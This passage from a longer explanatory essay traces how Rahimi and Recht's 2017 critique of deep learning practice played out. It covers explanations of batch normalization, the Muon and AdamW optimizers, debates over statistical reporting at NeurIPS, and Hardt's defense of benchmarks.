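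Rahimi and Recht kept two other examples, both from TensorFlow's public list of issues, in which changing the order in which the program adds numbers led gradient descent to "dramatically different basins", meaning different valleys of the loss. Order matters because a computer rounds after every addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, while doing the subtraction first leaves 1. The problem persists in PyTorch, another widely used machine learning library, whose developers warn in its documentation that different hardware may add numbers in different orders and produce different results.

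The two reports are better evidence than Boris's email because neither involves an invalid setting. But the addendum doesn't include any information about how good the different valleys were. If they gave the same test error, the difference would only inconvenience people trying to reproduce a result exactly. It would be useful to compare the difference with the spread between runs that start from different random weights, which researchers already accept as normal.

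### Batch normalization

Batch normalization is a layer that rescales each internal value of a network using the current batch of examples. It subtracts the batch average $\mu$, divides by the batch's standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that the network learns:

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015. They said it speeds up training by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs that occurs as the layers before it learn. Rahimi asked his listeners whether they wanted to know why reducing this shift would speed up gradient descent, to see evidence that batch normalization reduces it, and to know what the shift is. The addendum's only change to this example is to restore a sentence he had skipped on stage, "But it works amazingly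 well in practice."

Within half a year, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the standard explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained an image classifier without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise added after each normalization layer. The noise's average and spread kept changing, which brought back the instability that batch normalization was supposed to remove. The noisy network's layer inputs were less stable than the plain network's, yet it trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the plain one. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

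Because "shift" could have meant something else, Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers update, which is closer to what would interfere with gradient descent. Batch normalization did not reduce this change either, and often increased it. In a 25-layer linear network, the gradients before and after the update were nearly unrelated with batch normalization but almost unchanged without it.

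Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient changes less from one point to the next and larger steps are safe. Early in training, the gradient along a step changed almost a hundred times less with batch normalization than without it. They also proved that batch normalization improves smoothness under certain conditions, and found that other ways of rescaling affected smoothness and training similarly.

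The evidence against covariate shift is stronger than the evidence for smoothness, because the noise experiment changed covariate shift directly and the benefit stayed. The study did not change smoothness while holding everything else fixed, so smoothness may cause faster training or merely accompany it. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests another possible cause. Rescaling a layer's output makes the length of its weight vector irrelevant, so training can adjust the direction and the length separately. The paper notes that Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, had also objected that nobody had rigorously shown covariate shift to be the reason.

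Batch normalization has since lost ground to layer normalization and its simpler relative RMSNorm, particularly in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. These methods compute their statistics within each token (a word or piece of a word, or a patch of an image) and don't depend on the rest of the batch. In 2025 LeCun, who had objected so strongly to the speech, was a co-author of a paper that questioned whether transformers need such layers at all. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, began by plotting what goes into the normalization layers of three trained networks against what comes out. In the deeper layers the points formed an S-shaped curve: about 99% fell on its nearly straight middle part, and the ends squashed the extreme values. So they replaced each layer with an S-shaped function that needs no statistics,

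$$\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta,$$

in which $\alpha$ is a single learned number.

The replacement did about as well as the original across images, speech, DNA and text. In language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the training loss was the same to within 0.01. When Zhu and colleagues removed the squashing, image classifiers failed to train. Without $\alpha$, the accuracy of one classifier fell from 82.5% to 81.1%. During training, $\alpha$ followed the inverse of the inputs' standard deviation, so the network had learned part of what normalization does. The starting value of $\alpha$ needed careful tuning in language models, and larger models needed smaller values.

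This is much closer to Rahimi's idea of a simple experiment than to an attempt at a record. Others quickly built on it. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives the S-shaped function from RMSNorm and proposes a related function that treats extreme values more like normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a large search for better functions. The best one, based on the bell curve's cumulative distribution, beat layer normalization in several fields, apparently because it did better on new data rather than because it fitted the training data more closely.

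None of this settles why batch normalization works. In preliminary tests, Zhu and colleagues had trouble replacing it with their function in ResNets, the image networks where it is standard. The squashing account may be right for transformers but omit what matters when a layer mixes information from different examples, as batch normalization does.

### Do models suit their optimizers?

On 11 December, Rahimi and Recht added a claim about optimizers, the methods that adjust a model's weights. They say that people alter a network's design until gradient descent, Adam or a similar optimizer can train it. The designs people keep therefore suit those methods, and a faster optimizer may lower the training error sooner but give a worse test error. Rahimi and Recht argue that gradient descent has no special learning properties. "Our models are simply selected to work well with backprop," they write,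 using a common name for gradient descent in neural networks.

They cite no experiment for this, and the part about special properties is too strong. If many sets of weights fit the training data equally well in linear regression, gradient descent ends at the one closest to its starting point, which acts as a mild preference for small weights. Grosse gives a related reason why speed can hurt. Transforming the inputs so that every direction has the same variance makes gradient descent converge much faster. But the high-variance directions often contain much of the signal, and the transformation removes the useful bias of learning them first. A faster method can thus do worse on new data even if nobody selected the model to suit the slower one. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) offers a theory of how batch size and Adam's two $\beta$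 settings push training towards sharper or flatter valleys.

For years the claim was hard to test on large models because nearly everyone trained them with Adam or AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step. Muon, introduced in 2024, has changed that. It treats the running average of a layer's gradients as a matrix $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and takes a step close to $UV^\top$. The step is about the same size in every direction, however weak the gradient there, which is what training the stalled linear network required. Shampoo, an older method, takes the same step if it uses only the latest gradient. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) derives a condition for when such steps should beat ordinary gradient steps. Roughly, the gradient must spread over at least as many directions as the layer's inputs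 do.

If the addendum's account is right, Muon should struggle with designs developed around Adam. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared it with AdamW on two small language models and two image tasks. They tried 23 settings for each optimizer on each task, then ran the chosen ones from five matched starting points. After the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs, by 12% on average. But its steps take more computation and took up over half the training time, and AdamW was ahead on the language models at equal time. Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. With one setting picked at random, it fell 13.7% short of its best result on average, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

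Results on larger models support the same conclusion. *Muon* (2025), a study of transformers at several sizes, reports that the optimizer reached a given loss with 48–52% of the computation AdamW needed. According to *MuonAll* (2025), another team used Muon to train a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens, after adding AdamW's shrinking of the weights and adjusting the step size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 were both trained with Muon, and that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. Among the 28 top-scoring language models listed in *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), every disclosed optimizer was a variant of Adam or Muon.

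So the prediction that faster optimizers often fail has not held up for Muon. This may be partly because language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so a lower training loss nearly always means a lower test loss. In the language runs of Akhtar and colleagues, training covered about 20 million tokens from a set of 100 million. But their image models were trained on 100 passes through the data, and Muon's lead in test loss was larger there. Cattaneo and Shigida expect repeated passes to matter more again as good data runs short, which would test the addendum's warning more severely.

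The idea of selection survives in a weaker form. People developed Muon on existing transformers, so optimizers also adapt to models, and Muon users still leave the embeddings and some other weights to AdamW. A direct test would develop one design under each optimizer and then swap them. The nearest thing is an experiment on trained weights. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), models with 1.2 billion parameters learned from general text with one optimizer and then went through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, with the same optimizer or the other. These are the average scores, in percent, for the models that had seen the most text:

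| Benchmark | AdamW, then AdamW | AdamW, then Muon | Muon, then AdamW | Muon, then Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 27.8 | 26.4 | 30.8 | 33.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 18.3 | 17.5 | 20.7 | 23.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 27.0 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.5 | 27.6 | 29.3 | 32.4 |

For models pretrained with Muon, fine-tuning with Muon was better on all four tests. For models pretrained with AdamW, that advantage mostly disappeared, and Muon was slightly worse on two tests, though by no more than the variation between runs. Weights seem to suit the optimizer that produced them, but the effect is modest and not universal. Models pretrained on an eighth as much text did better with Muon on three of the four tests, even when they had been pretrained with AdamW. In the same study, fine-tuning with Muon gave the higher average for five of six published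 Llama and Qwen models.

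## The call for simple experiments from 2018 to 2026

Early in 2018 Rahimi followed LeCun's advice to work on the problem himself. He described the kind of understanding he wanted in a post on Recht's blog, *Lessons from Optics, The Other Deep Learning* (2018).

### What a lens designer knows

Rahimi says the field has no common language for explaining why each layer of a deep network is there, though an engineer who has to improve somebody else's network may presume that each layer has a reason. He compares the network to a camera lens with 36 elements. A lens designer starts from a well-known arrangement, simulates it, inserts an element to correct a flaw in the image, and lets a numerical optimizer adjust the shapes and positions. People build deep networks in much the same way, but the lens designer can explain what each element does to the light.

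Rahimi credits his idea to the way people teach optics. Ray optics simplifies wave optics, which approximates Maxwell's equations, which follow from quantum physics. Engineers can work with the simplest theory that covers their problem. Rahimi wanted a similar set of theories for neural networks, with quantities they could calculate on the back of an envelope.

LeCun had said that the telescope came before the theory of optics. Rahimi replies that Galileo understood light well enough to magnify ten times, but not well enough to remove the colored fringes that a simple lens produces. The later history of the problem supports simple experiments more than it supports theory. Newton concluded from his own theory that no practical combination of lenses could remove the fringes. In the 1750s the London optician John Dollond tested that conclusion with a glass prism inside a prism of water, found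 that Newton was wrong, and went on to sell lenses that largely corrected the problem.

Rahimi then listed six observations about training and spent a Saturday afternoon matching them with published explanations. He found that people disagreed even about the observations. Many researchers believed, for example, that a network does better on new data if training ends in a broad valley of the loss rather than a narrow one. Rahimi thought this was logically impossible. One difficulty appears in a network that computes $w_1w_2x$. If we multiply $w_1$ by 10 and divide $w_2$ by 10, the network makes the same predictions, but the loss curves a hundred times more sharply in one direction and a hundred times less sharply in the other.

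He could not arrange the explanations into layers either, and suspected that some were false. He and a few colleagues had started to catalogue the field's mental models and test them by experiment, a far bigger job than the simple experiments the speech had called for. He noted that optics had taken 300 years to develop.

### From complaint to practice

That spring Rahimi also wrote a short position paper, *Winner's Curse?* (2018), with D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Alex Wiltschko. It was more modest than his other contribution and easier to use. *Winner's Curse?* argues that results in machine learning had improved faster than the standard of the experiments behind them. The title comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. The top score on a leaderboard is likely to be too high for a similar reason. If the scores of ten equally good methods vary by chance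 with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of the ten will on average look about three quarters of a point better than it is.

The paper recommends ablation, removing the parts of a new method one at a time to see what each contributes. Hutson (2018), in *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?*, a report for *Science*, gives the example of a leading translation program. Other researchers stripped out most of its complexity and it translated better, so its inventors had evidently not known which parts mattered.

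Sliced analysis means breaking a score down by type of example. Suppose a new classifier raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on nine tenths of the test set and lowers it from 80% to 70% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 89% to 89.8%, so a paper that reports only the total would show an improvement. Sculley and his co-authors also wanted researchers to tune old methods as carefully as new ones, test models on unusual data, and report at least one case in which the new method does not outperform the old ones.

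Tuning needs particular care because it can reverse a comparison. *Show Your Work* (2019), which echoes *Winner's Curse?*, points to cases where the improvement came purely from more tuning. It proposes that researchers report how good a result one should expect after trying $n$ settings. If $V$ is the validation score (the score on data held back for choosing settings) of a setting picked at random, the expected best of $n$ is

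$$\sum_v v\,\bigl[P(V\le v)^n-P(V<v)^n\bigr].$$

Suppose method A scores 80 with any setting, while method B scores 85 with one setting in ten and 75 with the others. B's expected best score is 76 after one try, overtakes A's at seven tries, and reaches almost 84 at twenty. Which method is better therefore depends on how many settings one can try, and a table with one number per method doesn't show this.

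Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, shared the worry about where gains come from. They also criticized papers for presenting speculation as explanation, using mathematics to impress rather than clarify, and giving technical terms misleading everyday names. The complaint about mathematics fits the addendum well, since a paper can be full of theorems and still not explain its results. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote for a debate workshop and did not claim to give a balanced picture. The worry was old, and they quoted Drew McDermott's 1976 warning to AI researchers that "if we can't criticize ourselves, someone else will save us the trouble".

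Hutson's report also shows that the two sides were still far from agreeing. François Chollet of Google told him that people choose step sizes by "folklore and magic spells". Recht recommended reducing questions to toy problems, as physicists do. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind wanted less emphasis on competitive testing, because a paper is more likely to be published if it beats a benchmark than if it explains how a method works. LeCun still rejected the comparison with alchemy. "It's not alchemy, it's engineering," he said. "Engineering is messy." He feared that a large shift of effort towards understanding would slow innovation and discourage people from using AI.

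That last point doesn't rebut Rahimi's comparison with optics, because designing a lens is engineering too. Lens designers also work by trial and adjustment, but they know why each element is there. LeCun's worry about cost is more substantial. An ablation of ten components takes at least ten extra training runs, which are cheap for a small network and very expensive for the largest ones.

### Recht against the checklist

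In 2021 NeurIPS began requiring a checklist from authors. Recht (2025) complains in *standard error of what now* that by July 2025 the checklist had grown to 3,800 words, twice its original length. The first version asked whether authors had reported error bars, for example over repeated runs from different random starting points. Recht finds that reasonable because it shows whether a result is stable. In 2023 the organizers added statistical significance, a measure of how easily chance alone could have produced a difference. A year later they also asked authors to explain how they had calculated their error bars and what assumptions they had made.

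Recht says nobody has shown that these rules improve the papers. He understands why regulators demand statistical tests before they approve a drug, but sees no comparable reason for these rules. Some benchmarks have only a few dozen questions, and he says AIME, which is taken from a mathematics competition, has 15. He suggests looking at the answers, since it would be interesting if a machine solved even one question.

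This is right if we want to know whether a machine can solve such problems at all. It is less convincing when a paper ranks two models. Suppose one model answers 9 of the 15 questions correctly and another answers 11. Their scores differ by 13 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 17 points if we treat the questions as independent samples from a larger set of similar ones. Looking at the answers would not tell us which model would do better on 15 new questions.

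Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, took the other side a week later. Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, fears an evaluation crisis like the replication crisis in social science, where many published results failed to hold up in later studies. In the discussion under her post, she says researchers try a method in a few situations and then write as if it were superior in general. She does not see significance tests as the answer she wants, and worries that statistics can lend "a guise of rigor" to weak work. But she asks what would bring the claims into line with the evidence if Recht rejects better reporting of uncertainty.

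Recht replied that he would require only openness about code, data and models. He likes the idea that a machine learning paper is now an advertisement for a pull request, a programmer's proposal to change shared software. Others can try the change and keep it if it helps, so they don't need a long appendix of robustness checks. He credits the field's progress to this practice, which the statistician David Donoho named frictionless reproducibility. Researchers share data, can rerun each other's code, and compete on common tests.

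He also says that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. For instance, if a model's training data included some of the test questions, adding a thousand more questions from the same source would only narrow the error bar around a misleading score. That is a good reason not to trust error bars alone, but they are still useful for measuring sampling error.

Openness is the better remedy when outsiders can afford to rerun the work. It helps less when a model costs millions of dollars to train, and not at all when the owner keeps the model secret. Recht knows this, and points out that the NeurIPS checklist includes a question about the normal approximation behind an error bar but does not require authors to release their code. He blames companies' influence over the conference.

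Hullman, who had not defended the checklist, felt that Recht had turned her into its defender. The statistician Andrew Gelman took a position between theirs. Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, calls the checklist "a nightmare of bureaucratic red tape", but denies that a bad checklist makes statistics "a bunch of arbitrary rules", as Recht had put it. He values preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data, but would not make it compulsory. Recht said he strongly agreed.

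By 2026 there was also less disagreement with Hullman. Conferences were considering AI reviewers that could check every submission for signs of rigor, and her *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026) warns against the idea. She accepts automatic checks for fake citations or for code that fails to reproduce the stated results, but objects to ranking papers by signs such as significance or robustness. A result that holds on many datasets may reflect a real ability, or the same leak of test data into all of them. She also expects authors to put their effort into whatever the reviewer measures and neglect what is harder to measure, such as better theory. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a blog post published the next day, expresses doubt that anyone can predict what would happen if machine learning suddenly required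 statistical significance.

### Has Recht changed his mind?

At first sight, Recht was defending in 2025 the very pursuit of benchmark scores that he and Rahimi had criticized in the addendum.

Much of Recht's position is the same, however. The 2017 speech already praised shared code and common benchmarks. The addendum rejected the idea of theorists policing the field, and Recht has since compared the committees that select conference papers to state bureaucrats writing "ornate policies for the masses". An error bar also doesn't explain why a method works, so one can oppose compulsory error bars and still want many more experiments that look for explanations.

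Recht's account of progress has changed more. In 2025 he says that the big ideas of the previous 15 years, such as larger image networks and Adam, came from a sense that something "feels right". This is close to LeCun's 2017 claim that new tricks come before theory. Recht also lists competitive testing among the causes of success, although the addendum had called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

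Recht has also become more doubtful about toy problems. In his reply to Hullman, he says that a transformer trained only on the orbits of planets can't teach us anything about large language models, because it lacks all the text they learn from. In 2018 he had recommended shrinking problems. The two views are compatible if a small experiment must keep whatever produces the effect in the large system, but then the researcher has to know or find out what that is. The change is Recht's alone, since Rahimi did not sign the 2025 posts.

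### Hardt's defense of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, who had once advised Rahimi to fix the field's problems, gives the strongest answer to the complaint about benchmarks. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published in October, Hardt (2026) asks why benchmarks worked at all. His earlier essay of the same title summarizes the argument. Statisticians prescribe keeping test data locked away, because people who choose models by their test scores will end up fitting quirks of the test data. But machine learning researchers put the data online and competed on it for years. Hardt accepts nearly every criticism of this practice, including the ethical ones, and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

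Recht himself provided some of the best evidence that the mistake was useful. In 2019 he and three colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image recognition benchmarks, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* treats this result as the cleanest evidence for the practical value of benchmarks.

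Researchers later trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but consists of noisy material from the web. The models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings, but not scores, carry over from one dataset to another.

So competition on benchmarks did lead researchers to better image models, and the addendum was too dismissive if it meant that beating a benchmark teaches us nothing. But a ranking compares whole models, so newcomers still can't use it to tell which part of a winning network matters, which was Rahimi's complaint to LeCun. Hardt's case also depends on the kind of controlled experiment the addendum had called for. Recht and his colleagues kept the models fixed and changed only the test images to explain a puzzling success.

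Hardt does not expect the old success to continue by itself. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarizes his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Language models learn from huge collections of web text, so one may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. Hardt suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

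Benchmarks that combine many tasks have a different weakness, which Hardt compares to the problems of voting systems. Adding a weaker model can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, and each model earns a point for every rival it beats on a task. A wins by 3 points to 2. If a weaker model C comes last on those three tasks but lands between B and A on the other two, B then has 7 points and A has 6, although neither has changed. As models overtake the people who grade them, using other models as judges helps only to a limited extent. Where the new model is at least as good as the judge, Hardt says, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

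### Small models and large ones

People still disagree about whether simple experiments can lead to a theory. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, in part from small settings that researchers can solve exactly. A review on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, responded that this work has had little practical use. The wider question of whether useful inventions need to wait for theory has also come up in a debate about AI alignment research, where people have quoted LeCun's 2017 response.

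The reviewer's objection matters because Rahimi had promised practical benefits, including faster work for newcomers. But it has at least one good counterexample. Greg Yang and colleagues used a theory of very wide networks to work out how the step size and other settings should change as a network grows. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model, which would have been too expensive to tune directly in the same way.

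Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar raised a different problem in a 2025 position paper, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They argue that several famous puzzles may hardly ever occur in practical applications. One of these is grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new questions correctly. A perfect explanation of grokking would be of limited use to someone whose models never show it. Jeffares and van der Schaar still see value in such puzzles as places to test broad theories. For Rahimi's program, this means that a researcher should check whether an effect appears in a realistic model before spending a year explaining it in a small one.

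Medicine, which Nguyen contrasts with deep learning, suggests that much can be done without an explanation. Doctors often don't know how a drug works, but they can rely on trials in which some patients received it and others didn't. An ablation provides the same kind of evidence about a layer in a network. It can show that the layer helps under the test conditions, but not why it helps or whether it would help elsewhere.
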